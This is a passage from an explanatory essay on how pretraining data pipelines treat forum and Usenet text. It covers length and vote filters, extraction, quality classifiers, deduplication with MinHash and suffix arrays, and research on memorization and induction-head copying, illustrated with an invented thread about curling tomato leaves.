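Dolma's Reddit filters removed comments under 500 characters, opening posts under 400, and anything over 40,000. Soldaini and colleagues set a lower minimum for posts because the ones they inspected seemed to be of higher quality.

The 500-character minimum would remove every message in the tomato thread, since the longest has 53 characters. Five hundred characters is roughly 90 words, so the filter must have removed nearly all thanks, follow-up questions and one-line corrections, leaving mostly longer explanations. This may contribute to any tendency of OLMo models to give long answers, though nobody has shown that by training a model without the filter.

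Comments also needed at least three votes, counted as upvotes minus downvotes. The researchers explained that low scores are more common deep in a thread and on content likely to provoke emotionally charged discussion. Ruth's correction, with two votes, fails this test as well, while the advice she was correcting passes. This could plausibly happen in real threads, because a correction comes later than the mistake and fewer people scroll down far enough to vote on it. The filter probably removed many insults, but it may also have removed a good deal of useful disagreement.

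The researchers also dropped posts that moderators had removed or users had deleted, posts marked as unsuitable for under-18s, and everything from 26,123 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that were banned or had too much adult content.

Other rules apply to web pages. C4's filters kept a line only if it ended in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark. They also discarded any page that contained a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms, so one post with a listed word was enough to remove a page of 200 forum posts.

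Soldaini and colleagues adopted only one of C4's rules, the punctuation rule, for Dolma's web text. It marked 22.7% of the characters for removal, and using it alone gave better results on their benchmarks than using the whole set of C4 rules.

That rule would delete the headers, attribution lines and signature from Ruth's original Usenet article, but keep Jane's question, Tom's answer and Ruth's reply, along with the ">" marks. A model could still work out that the text had three levels of quotation, but it would not have the writers' names.

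Real Usenet articles could lose far more, because posters usually broke their lines at a fixed width, often in the middle of a sentence. Unless software rejoined those lines first, the rule would delete every line that didn't end a sentence.

The rule also deletes lines that end in a smiley. In a 1994 post in the Usenet Corpus sample on Hugging Face, someone comments on another person's view with "A very 'unbiased' opinion :-)". The rule would delete this line but keep it if it ended in a full stop. Over a large archive, such deletions could make people look slightly less friendly than they were.

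### Finding the conversation on a web page

Before developers can filter a forum page, they have to use an extraction program to separate its text from the menus, buttons and advertisements. Falcon's developers used trafilatura, and the Allen Institute used Resiliparse for Olmo 3. Both programs can keep or leave out readers' comments, depending on the settings.

Extractors work best when a page has one obvious main text, such as a news article. In a forum topic, every post could be part of the main text. An extractor may keep the opening post and drop the replies, or keep all the posts but lose the names and boxes that separated them. In the second case, Tom's answer and Ruth's objection become consecutive paragraphs that seem to come from one person who changes their mind. Almazrouei and colleagues describe removing menus, navigation buttons and like counters, but they don't mention comments,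 so we can't tell from their account how much discussion reached Falcon through web pages.

Many developers then use a classifier to decide which pages are good enough to keep. An influential classifier comes from DCLM, a web corpus released in 2024. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's paper on its models of that name, DCLM's examples of good text came from two datasets. One, OpenHermes-2.5, consists largely of machine-written answers to instructions. The other, ELI5, contains questions and answers from r/explainlikeimfive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier uses fastText, a simple method based on words and short word sequences, so it can recognise the style of a helpful explanation more easily than it can tell whether the explanation is right.

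A forum can have some influence over models that have no forum source. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The parts of Dolma that OLMo 2's developers reused do not include Reddit. But the model's web pages were the 10% that DCLM's classifier ranked highest, so the taste of one subreddit's users still helped determine which pages it trained on.

For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute trained its own classifier. The good examples were the same two datasets plus two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat, and the bad examples were a sample of ordinary web text. The developers sorted pages into 24 topics, ranked them by score within each topic, and repeated the best ones. An example in *Olmo 3* discards the bottom 40% of pages and uses the top 5% seven times.

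A page that reads like a patient Reddit explanation, or like a chatbot's answer, therefore had a better chance of being included and repeated. This could strengthen an assistant-like manner in a base model before any post-training. But the developers judged the procedure by benchmark scores, not by its effect on conversation. They also sorted pages by topic rather than format, so the procedure did not control how many came from forums.

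### Threads rewritten as questions and answers

Some developers now take facts from threads and discard the conversation. Olmo 3's main pretraining mix has no separate Reddit source, but the model does train on Reddit data during midtraining, a shorter stage of training on selected data between pretraining and post-training.

To build the Reddit-to-Flashcards dataset, the Allen Institute chose subreddits on academic subjects and paired opening posts with comments. It used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to rewrite each pair as multiple-choice questions in seven formats. The full set has 21.6 billion tokens, of which 5.9 billion went into the 100-billion-token midtraining mix. The documents average about 58 tokens.

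Jane's post and Tom's reply might become a multiple-choice question about why tomato leaves curl, with Tom's guess of overwatering as the correct answer and three invented alternatives. The question would leave out Ruth's objection, because a pair includes only one post and one reply. It would also omit Jane's uncertainty and Tom's "Probably". The rewriting model might notice a mistake, but it would have to rely on its own knowledge.

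The researchers tested the dataset with two training runs of 10 billion tokens. One used only web pages, and the other replaced half of them with flashcards. The flashcards raised scores by three points on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and by over two points on a group of multiple-choice tests outside science and mathematics. This is decent evidence that either the facts or the practice with multiple-choice questions helped, but the experiment can't separate the two. It also has little bearing on dialogue habits.

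Developers rewrite ordinary web pages too. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares several target formats, including FAQs, tutorials and tables, and reports scores on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics, none of which tests conversation. If a forum page were rewritten as an FAQ, several people's posts would become a list of questions with answers in a single voice. A model trained on it could pick up a tidy question-and-answer style that none of the original posters had used.

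Midtraining also included demonstrations written for assistants, which the developers had to linearize too. *Olmo 3* reports that they joined the messages with blank lines instead of the special markers that separate speakers in post-training, after small experiments comparing the two. A blank line also separates paragraphs, so the model has to infer from the wording when the speaker changes, much as readers of a badly extracted forum page do.

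### Replies without their quotations

Processing can also damage the link between a reply and its target inside a single message, for example by removing the text the reply quotes. According to the Usenet Corpus's description on Hugging Face, its curator kept lines beginning with ">" because they give useful context, but quotations are missing from many of the sample rows.

One row, from comp.sys.mac.advocacy in June 2009, has an attribution line for a poster called zara. The next line is "Bzzzz. The specs were developed by Intel." The person replying to zara wrote that line, and whatever zara wrote about the specs is missing.

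Besides the quotations marked with colons, some marked with vertical bars survived in posts from comp.unix.shell (1993) and comp.std.c (2002). A comp.os.minix post from 1998 even has intact lines beginning ": >>", so the program that removed the other quotations probably checked only the first character of each line.

The samples may not be typical of the full corpus. According to the description, the corpus also has scrambled message identifiers and no email addresses in its author fields, but the sample rows contain ordinary identifiers and partly disguised addresses. The samples may therefore come from a different version than the one described, and the licensed corpus could still contain the quotations.

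Removing quoted text does the most damage to interleaved replies. In a December 2007 row from comp.sys.mac.advocacy, the reply begins "Not after the Army pinned a bullseye to it." and the next line is "No, I don't remember that." These lines almost certainly answered two separate remarks, but without those remarks they read as one confused paragraph.

A model trained on many such rows might well shift every speaker label by one turn, so that it continues a prompt ending in "Jane wrote:" with a retort to Jane instead of something she could have said.

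It would also learn to disagree without reference to what the other person had said. A 2001 reply in comp.std.c opens, directly after the attribution line, with the single word "False." Suppose that a quarter of the claims people quote in a newsgroup are wrong, and that posters answer "False" to 34% of the wrong claims and 2% of the right ones. With the quotations in place, a model can learn to tell these cases apart. Without them, it can learn only the overall rate:

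0.25 × 0.34 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.10

The model would give "False" a probability of 10% whether the claim was right or wrong. People in the newsgroup were responding to each other's claims, but the model would learn only how often they objected. A model would learn the opposite convention from rows with colons or vertical bars, where the words after an attribution line belong to the person named in that line. A model trained on both conventions would have to infer which one applied from the newsgroup or the next character.

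## What deduplication studies show about repeated posts

When a reply quotes an earlier post, keeping the quotation repeats that text in the training data, but deleting it removes the reply's context. A provocative post in a busy newsgroup might appear again in twenty replies. Most developers of large corpora therefore deduplicate them in some way, and several research groups have trained models with and without deduplication. They used web pages and mixed corpora such as the Pile, never a Usenet archive, and they measured test scores and how much training text the models recited, but not how the models conversed.

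### Where the repetition comes from

Threaded archives contain many copies of text besides quotations. People post the same message separately to several newsgroups, repost FAQs regularly, and sign their posts with the same signature. Someone with 5,000 posts may have left 5,000 copies of one signature. Several websites may mirror the same mailing list, each with its own menus around the messages, and a crawler will collect them all. Reddit users also paste the same jokes, known as copypasta, into many discussions.

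The University of Alberta's download page gives a rough figure for Usenet. Shaoul and Westbury's corpus shrank from 30 billion words to 7 billion, a loss of about 77%, when they removed quoted lines and any paragraph that appeared more than twice.

Shaoul and Westbury applied both rules before counting again, so the figure doesn't show how much of the text was quotation. A paragraph that five people quoted would have broken both rules. The 30 billion words also understate the original repetition, because they had already discarded any message whose body was identical to another's. This would have removed most messages that people posted separately to several groups.

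Shaoul and Westbury's 500-word minimum has the opposite effect, because it favoured people who quoted too much. A 20-word reply passed if it included a 480-word quotation but failed if the quotation was trimmed. The figures in VARIENG's catalogue suggest that this happened, since they average 267 words per text, which is possible only if many texts met the minimum by including words that were later removed. In ordinary Usenet messages, the repeated share may well have been lower than 77%.

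### Three ways to find a copy

Exact hashing is the deduplication method that takes the least computation. A hash function turns a text into a short code, and identical texts always get the same code, so a program can compare codes instead of texts. Changing a single comma produces a different code, so hashing whole messages will find a joke pasted unchanged, but not an FAQ reposted with a new date at the top.

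Exact-substring matching finds long passages that two documents share word for word, even if the surrounding text differs. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) joined all the documents in a dataset into one long string and built a suffix array, which lists every position in the string, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. If a passage occurs twice, its two starting positions are neighbours in the list, so a single pass through the list finds the repeats. When two documents shared at least 50 tokens in a row, they deleted the passage from one of them.

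MinHash finds documents that are mostly alike. It treats each document as a set of *n*-grams, which are overlapping runs of *n* words, and estimates the Jaccard index of two such sets:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of *n*-grams that occur in both divided by the number that occur in either. Identical documents score 1, and documents with no *n*-gram in common score 0.

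Comparing every pair in a collection of billions would take far too long. The program instead hashes all the *n*-grams in a document and keeps only the smallest code. The chance that two documents have the same smallest code is equal to their Jaccard index, so repeating this with many hash functions gives a good estimate. To find likely matches quickly, the program sorts each document's codes into *r* buckets of *b* codes and looks for pairs that agree on every code in at least one bucket. Two documents with similarity *s* will do so with probability

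1 − (1 − *s*^*b*)^*r*

which stays close to zero for dissimilar documents and then rises steeply.

### A quoted post in numbers

Suppose that Tom writes a 40-word post in five lines of eight words, and that Ruth quotes all of it and adds ten words of her own. Tom's post contains 36 word 5-grams (40 − 4). Ruth's reply has 50 words and therefore 46 5-grams, which include all of Tom's. If the program ignores the quote marks, the similarity is

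36 / 46 = 0.78

If it counts each ">" as a word, Ruth's reply has 55 words and 51 5-grams. The marks break every 5-gram that runs from one line to the next. Each line of eight words still has four 5-grams of its own, so the two messages share 5 × 4 = 20, and together they contain 36 + 51 − 20 = 67. The similarity falls to

20 / 67 = 0.30

Zhang and colleagues removed documents from OPT's training data at a similarity of 0.95 or more, so with 5-grams Ruth's reply would be kept by either count. With the marks ignored, it would be removed only if she had added just one word. "Agreed" would give 36/37, or 0.97, while "Me too" would give 36/38, or just under 0.95. The limit rises with the length of the quotation. Under a 400-word quotation, a reply of up to 20 words would count as a copy, and the program might keep either the original or the reply.

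Other developers chose lower thresholds. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) aimed to match web pages that were at least 75% similar, using 5-grams and 14 buckets of eight codes. By the formula above, these settings would have an 88% chance of matching Ruth's reply to Tom's post if the marks were ignored, and about a 0.1% chance if they were counted. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) describes a cleaned version of RedPajama that used a threshold of 0.8 and 13-grams. With 13-grams, the similarity between the two posts would be 28/38, or 0.74, if the marks were ignored and zero if they were counted, because no run of 13 words fits on a line of eight.

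The ">" marks prevent exact-substring matching in the same way. Tom's 40 words are probably at least 50 tokens, enough for a match, but the ">" at the start of every line splits them into pieces that are each too short.

Two replies that quote the same post are easier to match with each other than with the original. If Omar also quotes Tom in full, his quotation has its marks in the same places as Ruth's, so a search for 50-token matches would delete one of the two quotations and leave Tom's post in place. Deduplication can therefore also produce replies without their quotations.

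Applied to a Usenet archive, the three methods should work roughly like this:

| Repeated text | Exact hash of the whole message | 50-token exact match | MinHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message posted separately to two groups | Found | Found if long enough | Found |
| A monthly FAQ with a new date | Missed | Found, apart from the changes | Found |
| A four-line signature | Missed | Found if it has 50 tokens | Missed, except in very short messages |
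| A quotation and its original | Missed | Missed because of the marks | Usually missed |
| The same quotation in two replies | Missed | Found if long enough | Depends on the amount of new text |

### How much repetition corpora contain

Lee and colleagues found that 3.04% of the documents in C4 were near-copies of others, and that 7.18% of its tokens belonged to repeated passages of at least 50 tokens. C4's makers had already removed duplicates by a simpler method, but one 61-word sentence of advice about wedding designs still occurred more than 60,000 times.

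Soldaini and colleagues removed far more from Dolma. From its web pages, they first discarded 53.2% of documents because they had the same address as another, then 14.9% of the rest because the text was identical or empty. A later step removed 18.7% of paragraphs. For Reddit, they removed repeated documents but not repeated paragraphs, partly to reduce copypasta. Since each comment was its own document, this would have caught a joke pasted as a whole comment, but not the same joke with a sentence of introduction.

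Zhang and colleagues wrote that the Pile was "particularly full of duplicate documents" and advised others to deduplicate it further. Some of its repetition was deliberate, since Gao and colleagues included their conversational sources twice.

Much repetition can remain in a corpus after near-identical documents are removed. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted repeated lines in a web corpus at that stage. Lines that occurred only once made up 54.2% of the text, lines that occurred two to four times made up 21.8%, and lines that occurred more than 20 times made up 11.1%. In the samples the researchers read, the most frequent lines were mainly menus, licences and advertisements, while the less frequent ones included quotations and ordinary paragraphs that people had reposted.

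### Repetition and recitation

Lee and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models to see how duplicates in training data affect what a model writes. One used the original C4, one used C4 without near-identical documents, and one used C4 without repeated 50-token passages. Each model then wrote 100,000 texts with no prompt. The researchers counted how many generated tokens belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens that also occurred in the training data.

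| Training text | Copied tokens after one pass | Copied tokens after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Without near-identical documents | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Without repeated passages | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplication cut recitation at least tenfold after one pass through the training data, and it didn't make the models worse at predicting new text. The model trained without deduplication recited much more when prompted. Given the first 32 tokens of a document that had duplicates, it closely reproduced the text that followed over 40% of the time.

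Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, studied how the number of copies of a passage in the training data affects how often a model reproduces it. They used models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on C4 or on OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit. The models generated a passage with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. The ratio would have been ten if they had reproduced the frequencies in their training data. The models hardly ever generated passages that occurred only once.

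Most of the measurements used 100-character passages, which are shorter than two lines of a typical Usenet post. Signatures and repeatedly quoted paragraphs are often longer, so the finding is relevant to forum archives even though the training text came from web pages.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile, the text that came before a passage and checked whether they produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The share of passages the models completed rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Kandpal and colleagues found a steeper curve, but they counted how often a passage came out unprompted rather than testing whether a model could produce it when given the preceding text.

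Longer prompts also raised the share of passages that the 6-billion-parameter model completed, from 33% with 50 tokens of context to 65% with 450. The sample deliberately over-represented repeated text.

Carlini and colleagues also tested the models that Lee and colleagues had trained on C4. Removing repeated passages reduced memorization from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus, but made no difference for those with more than about 100. This is probably because no practical method finds every copy, so a passage with hundreds of copies can still have many left after deduplication.

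A comparison with OPT is harder to interpret. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorized a smaller share of the Pile than a GPT-Neo model with 125 million. Zhang and colleagues deduplicated OPT's training data, but they also left out several parts of the Pile, so OPT may never have trained on some of the test passages.

### Copies with small changes

Quote marks hide many copies from deduplication programs, so it matters whether an altered copy affects a model as an exact repeat would. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) tested this in *The mosaic memory of large language models*. They invented 100-token passages and further trained four existing models on text that included these passages and altered copies of them. They then measured how reliably they could tell from a model's probabilities which passages had been in that text, and used this to calculate how many exact copies would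 have had the same effect as one altered copy.

| How the copy differed | Value of one altered copy, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between every 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between every 20 | 0.70 |
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Paraphrased by another language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

A quotation with a ">" on every line most resembles the copy with one extra token after every 20, since a Usenet line is very roughly 20 tokens long. Shilov and colleagues didn't test ">" marks, which are more predictable than random tokens and might be even easier for a model to ignore. If the value of 0.83 carries over, a post and four full quotations of it have about the same effect on memorization as 4.3 exact copies (1 + 4 × 0.83). The marks would then keep a deduplication program from detecting most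 of the repetition but do little to stop the model from memorizing the post.

*Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) found that altered copies are harder to detect when the changes are evenly spaced. Replacing four evenly spaced tokens in a 100-token passage was enough to hide the copy from a search for 50-token matches, while replacing tokens at random positions took eight. Software that marks every quoted line also spaces its changes evenly. Shilov et al. also searched the Pile and found that almost 30% of its repeated passages had at least one other copy with no more than four tokens changed.

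Their later paper examines SlimPajama, whose developers had already removed near-identical documents. For passages with about 1,000 exact copies, the researchers estimated another 4,000 near-copies that differed by at most 14 edits. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ only in the name and a few facts.

The low values for paraphrases suggest that a model memorizes wording more than meaning. If the dozens of people Von Rospach complained about all posted the same answer in their own words, a model should not be especially likely to reproduce any of those wordings verbatim.

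Answers may still be redundant when their wording differs. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared how different documents would change a model's parameters during training. In weaker models, the changes from a document and its translation were often no more similar in direction than those from two unrelated documents. They became more similar as models became more capable. A capable model may therefore learn little from the twentieth person who explains why tomato leaves curl, even if that person's wording is original.

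Kazdan and colleagues also trained small models on limited pools of documents, using exact repeats to represent documents that share a meaning. The shortage of unique text did little harm to the smallest models but more to larger ones. The models had at most 344 million parameters, and exact repeats are a worst case, so the result is only a rough guide to how much repeated answers would harm a current model.

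### Test scores with and without duplicates

Less recitation doesn't always mean a better model. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile and on a deduplicated copy of it. Deduplicating with MinHash at a threshold of 0.87 reduced the Pile from 334 billion tokens to 207 billion. They found that deduplication had "no clear benefit on language modeling performance".

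Biderman and colleagues suggest that the deliberate repetition in the Pile may do less harm than people expect from duplicates, or that other researchers saw gains from deduplication because their text was worse to begin with. The comparison is also complicated because every model trained on about 300 billion tokens, so those trained on the smaller, deduplicated corpus went through it roughly one and a half times, which put some repetition back. Deduplication presumably also undid the doubling of Stack Exchange and the other conversational sources, so the two sets of models differed in their mix of text.

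The deduplicated Pythia models also memorized only slightly less than the others, according to *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), whereas deduplicating C4 had reduced memorization tenfold. The extra half pass over the data may be one reason. Another may be that Biderman and colleagues removed near-identical documents but not passages shared by otherwise different documents.

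*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports a clearer gain from deduplication. Falcon's developers removed both near-identical documents and repeated passages from web pages, and found that weaker MinHash settings like those used for the Pile led to worse models. Deduplication also reduces the leakage of training data, which is why *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) recommends it for any model that people will use.

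More deduplication can also be worse than less. FineWeb comes from 96 Common Crawl snapshots of the web, taken over about ten years, so many pages appear repeatedly. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-copies across all the snapshots, starting with the newest, which left 4 trillion tokens. A model with 1.71 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion of those tokens, scored little better than one trained without deduplication. Deduplicating each snapshot separately then left 20 trillion tokens and gave better scores, level with those from RefinedWeb.

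To find out why, they looked at a snapshot from 2013. Deduplication across all the snapshots had removed about 90% of its text, so they trained one model on the remaining text and another on the discarded text, which they first deduplicated within that snapshot alone. The discarded text produced the better model. Pages that stay online for years also appear in later snapshots, so much of the text unique to 2013 was advertising and lists of keywords.

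Mailing-list archives tend to stay online, so under FineWeb's final method an archived thread could be in the corpus once for every snapshot that included it, up to 96 times. Penedo and colleagues suspect that deduplication helps mainly by removing very large groups of copies, and that removing groups of fewer than about 100 can do harm. They may be right about benchmark scores, but the work on memorization suggests that a model would be much more likely to recite a thread with dozens of copies than one that appears once.

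### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent pipelines still remove near-identical documents, but their developers increasingly decide separately how many copies to keep. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a multilingual pipeline that searches all the documents in each language for near-copies, keeps one from each group, and records the group's size. The developers use that size to decide how often to repeat the document, a method they call rehydration. It improved results even in languages where deduplication had helped little or not at all.

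Wang and colleagues made a similar decision about individual lines and sentences. They trained 30-billion-parameter models on 295 billion tokens from differently processed versions of FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks.

| Processing | Tokens left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 |
| Near-identical documents removed | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 |
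| The same, then exact-substring matching | 937 billion | 52.79 |
| The same, then one copy kept of each repeated line or sentence | 800 billion | 52.14 |
| The same, then copies kept according to frequency and length | 905 billion | 52.90 |

Removing whole duplicate documents slightly lowered the average score, and removing repeated passages as well raised it. The two best methods differ by only 0.11 points, and Wang and colleagues give no margins of error, so their ranking means little. Keeping a single copy of everything scored lower than both methods, which is consistent with FineWeb's results on excessive deduplication.

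Their rule for the number of copies to keep, *T*, depends on how many times a line occurs (*C*) and how many characters it has (*L*):

*T* = 1 + (*g* − 1) × *a*, rounded up

where *g* = *C* × 0.97^(*C* − 1), and *a* = 1 − *L*/512 or zero, whichever is larger.

If five people quote the same 70-character line with the same marks, *g* is 4.43 and *a* is 0.86, so *T* is 3.96, which rounds up to 4, and only one of the five quotations would lose the line. If the line belongs to a signature that appears in a thousand posts, *g* is practically zero and the rule keeps one copy. A further rule restores any deleted run of fewer than 100 characters. A four-line signature would therefore disappear from all but one or a few posts, while a signature of one short line could survive in every post.

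No deduplication pipeline removes every duplicate. Developers often split a corpus into shards and deduplicate each one separately, which leaves copies that are in different shards. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that deduplicating across the whole corpus would have removed another 45% of the documents from a version of RefinedWeb that had been deduplicated in 16 shards. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that near-identical documents and reworded templates survive even aggressive deduplication.

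### From recitation to conversation

These experiments directly support only one conversational effect, which is verbatim recitation. An assistant might answer with the exact wording of an old FAQ, or add a stranger's signature to its reply. Both are most likely when the training data contained many copies of the text and the user's message closely matches what came before it. The test that Carlini and colleagues used is closer to a user pasting the first half of an FAQ than to one asking a question in their own words. The experiments also used base models, and post-training may change how readily an assistant recites.

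Kandpal and colleagues measured passages of 100 characters or more, and the other two groups used passages of 50 tokens, so their results don't show that a model must overuse a stock phrase like "Hope this helps". A long passage usually recurs because somebody copied it, but millions of people have independently chosen to end a post with that phrase. A model that predicts it often may only be matching what people wrote.

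Deduplication may also treat stock phrases differently from one corpus to another. Wang and colleagues' method would leave most of them in place, because it joins very short lines to their neighbours before looking for copies. Dolma's method deduplicates by paragraph, which Soldaini and colleagues define as any text that ends in a line break, so it would delete nearly every copy of "Thanks in advance." on a line of its own after the first. This could make a model trained on Dolma's web pages a little less likely to sign off with such phrases, but none of these researchers counted them in a model's replies.

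Repetition might also give some posters too much influence. People who write a lot supply more training text, and deduplication won't change that, because most of their messages are different. Quotation gives particular messages more weight, since a post that nine others quote in full occurs ten times. People quote what they want to answer, so if Templeton's joke about outrageous posts is right, a disproportionate share of the extra copies would be of messages by the people who provoked the most replies.

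Even so, nine of those ten copies would have a ">" on every line. A model could learn from them what people on Usenet tended to quote without becoming more likely to write that way in its own replies. Training one model on an archive with its quotations and another on the same archive without them would help settle this. The University of Alberta's page also lists the unreduced text for 2005 to 2009, which could serve as the first version. Removing only the quoted lines from a copy would produce the second.

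## How quoting may teach a model to copy and to track speakers

A quotation affects a model differently depending on whether the original post is in the same training document. If it is, the model can predict the quotation by copying it. If not, the model can only predict it from what it has already memorized. Copying matters more for conversation than memorization does, because it lets a model repeat anything a user types, including sentences nobody has written before.

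### What a model gains by copying

Suppose a web page shows a 12-token question from Jane and, below it, a reply in which Tom quotes the whole question. If a model can't copy and gives each quoted token a probability of 0.05, its loss is 3.0 nats per token.

A model that can copy will still find the first quoted word hard, because Tom could have quoted some other sentence. After "My", though, it can find the same word in Jane's post and follow her text from there. If it gives each of the other 11 tokens a probability of 0.95, they cost only 0.05 each:

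Without copying: 12 × 3.0 = 36.0

With copying: 3.0 + 11 × 0.05 = 3.6

In an invented example, the average penalty per token, called the cross-entropy, falls from 3.0 to 0.3. Any long quotation becomes easy to predict after its first few words, so training strengthens whatever parts of the model do the copying.

A quotation can teach the model to copy only if the original text is in the same context. In an archive that stores each article as a separate document, Ruth's article contains Jane's question only once, so the model has nothing to copy it from. A forum page with quotations, or a thread that developers have joined into one document, contains both copies.

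### Induction heads

Models copy largely by means of attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers of a model work together. In the tomato thread, the process would go like this:

1. As the model reads Jane's question, the first head adds to each token a record of the token before it. The record on "tomato" shows that "My" came before it.
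2. The model reaches "My" in Tom's quotation. The second head looks for an earlier token whose record matches "My", and finds "tomato".
3. The second head raises the probability that "tomato" comes next.
4. "Tomato" is now the current token, and the same steps lead to "leaves", then "are", and so on to the end of the question.

The second head is called an induction head. Olsson and colleagues identify these heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes it more likely to come next. The model can't have memorized a random sequence, so it must be applying a general rule. It could therefore learn the rule from computer code and use it on a question about tomatoes.

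A ">" at the start of a line briefly interrupts copying, because the line's first word now follows the mark instead of the word it followed in the original. Exact matching would fail at that word and resume at the next. Olsson and colleagues also found heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, which may help the model copy past the mark.

In the models studied, induction heads appeared suddenly, early in training. At the same time, the models became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced this ability. For large models, the evidence linking the heads to this ability was mostly correlational.

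Later experiments support a causal role for induction heads, though not an exclusive one. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing only the strongest head from very small models clearly reduced copying in one OPT and two Pythia models, but had a weak or insignificant effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing a different component from the same layer did at least comparable damage.

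Models can also repeat an idea without repeating its wording. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (*The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, 2025) found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words by meaning and helps with translation. When they disabled the heads that copy individual tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. An assistant that restates a question in its own words may be using this second kind of head.

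### Which text teaches copying

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, generated artificial text to test how two properties of text affect induction heads. Frequency is how often a token has already occurred in the same sequence, and reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. The strength of a model's induction heads was more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency.

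Quotation is very reliable. All 12 tokens in Tom's quotation have occurred before, and 11 of them lead to the same next token, which is a reliability of 92%. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a boundary above which induction heads form:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

If only 1% of tokens were repeats, they would have to be about 89% reliable for induction heads to form. By this formula, quotation could produce induction heads even in text with hardly any other repetition. But ordinary text has plenty of other repetition, and Aoyama and colleagues report that a natural passage of 1,024 tokens without a repeated pair of tokens is very rare.

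Clustering can have a similar effect. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained models on sequences of handwritten characters and their labels. In "bursty" sequences, the character the model had to label had already appeared three times. Models trained on more of these sequences were better at using the labels in the sequence and worse at recalling labels from training. They could do both when a few characters were common and many were rare, as with words in natural language.

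That experiment used images, but Chan and colleagues cite language research as evidence that words cluster too. One of these studies, *Beyond word frequency* (2009), mainly used Usenet groups, including talk.origins, where people discussed evolution and creationism. It covers long periods rather than single messages, so it shows that Usenet vocabulary was bursty but not how much quoting contributed.

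Text can also repeat a pattern without repeating the exact wording. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of phrases that follow the same template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "Infant mortality in 2013". They replaced the last token of the second phrase with a random one, then trained GPT-2 models further on the altered text. The models' accuracy at learning tasks from examples in a prompt fell by 51%, compared with about 2% when the researchers replaced the same number of tokens at random.

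Even when pairs ending in the same two tokens were left intact, accuracy fell by 38%, and by 82% on a simple copying task. Training on text that contains no exact copies may therefore still make a model better at copying. The random replacements also taught the models that patterns break, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect of simply leaving such phrases out.

Forum threads are full of these patterns. Post after post may open with a greeting, offer a suggestion and end with a signature. Most of this repetition would remain without the quotations.

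The most direct evidence that repeated text teaches copying is an experiment by Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained billion-parameter models on 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile. For one model, they left the text unchanged but excluded from the training loss every token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same context, which was 31.7% of all tokens. By the end of training, this model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary model at repeating random sequences.

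To check whether training on fewer tokens explained this result, they trained a third model with the same number of tokens excluded at random. After 5,000 training steps, it repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, almost the same as the ordinary model's 93.7%. The model that was not trained to copy reached 13.3%.

That model could still learn from examples when it had to produce a new answer. On 34 tasks where the correct answer did not appear in the examples, it averaged 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model. The ordinary model probably lost points by copying answers from the examples. Practice at copying can therefore make a model repeat what it has just read instead of answering.

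### Repetition within and across documents

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, found that repetition can also damage copying. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of mostly unique text, with a small part repeated many times. When an 800-million-parameter model saw 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that repeats made up 10% of its training, it predicted new text only about as well as a 400-million-parameter model.

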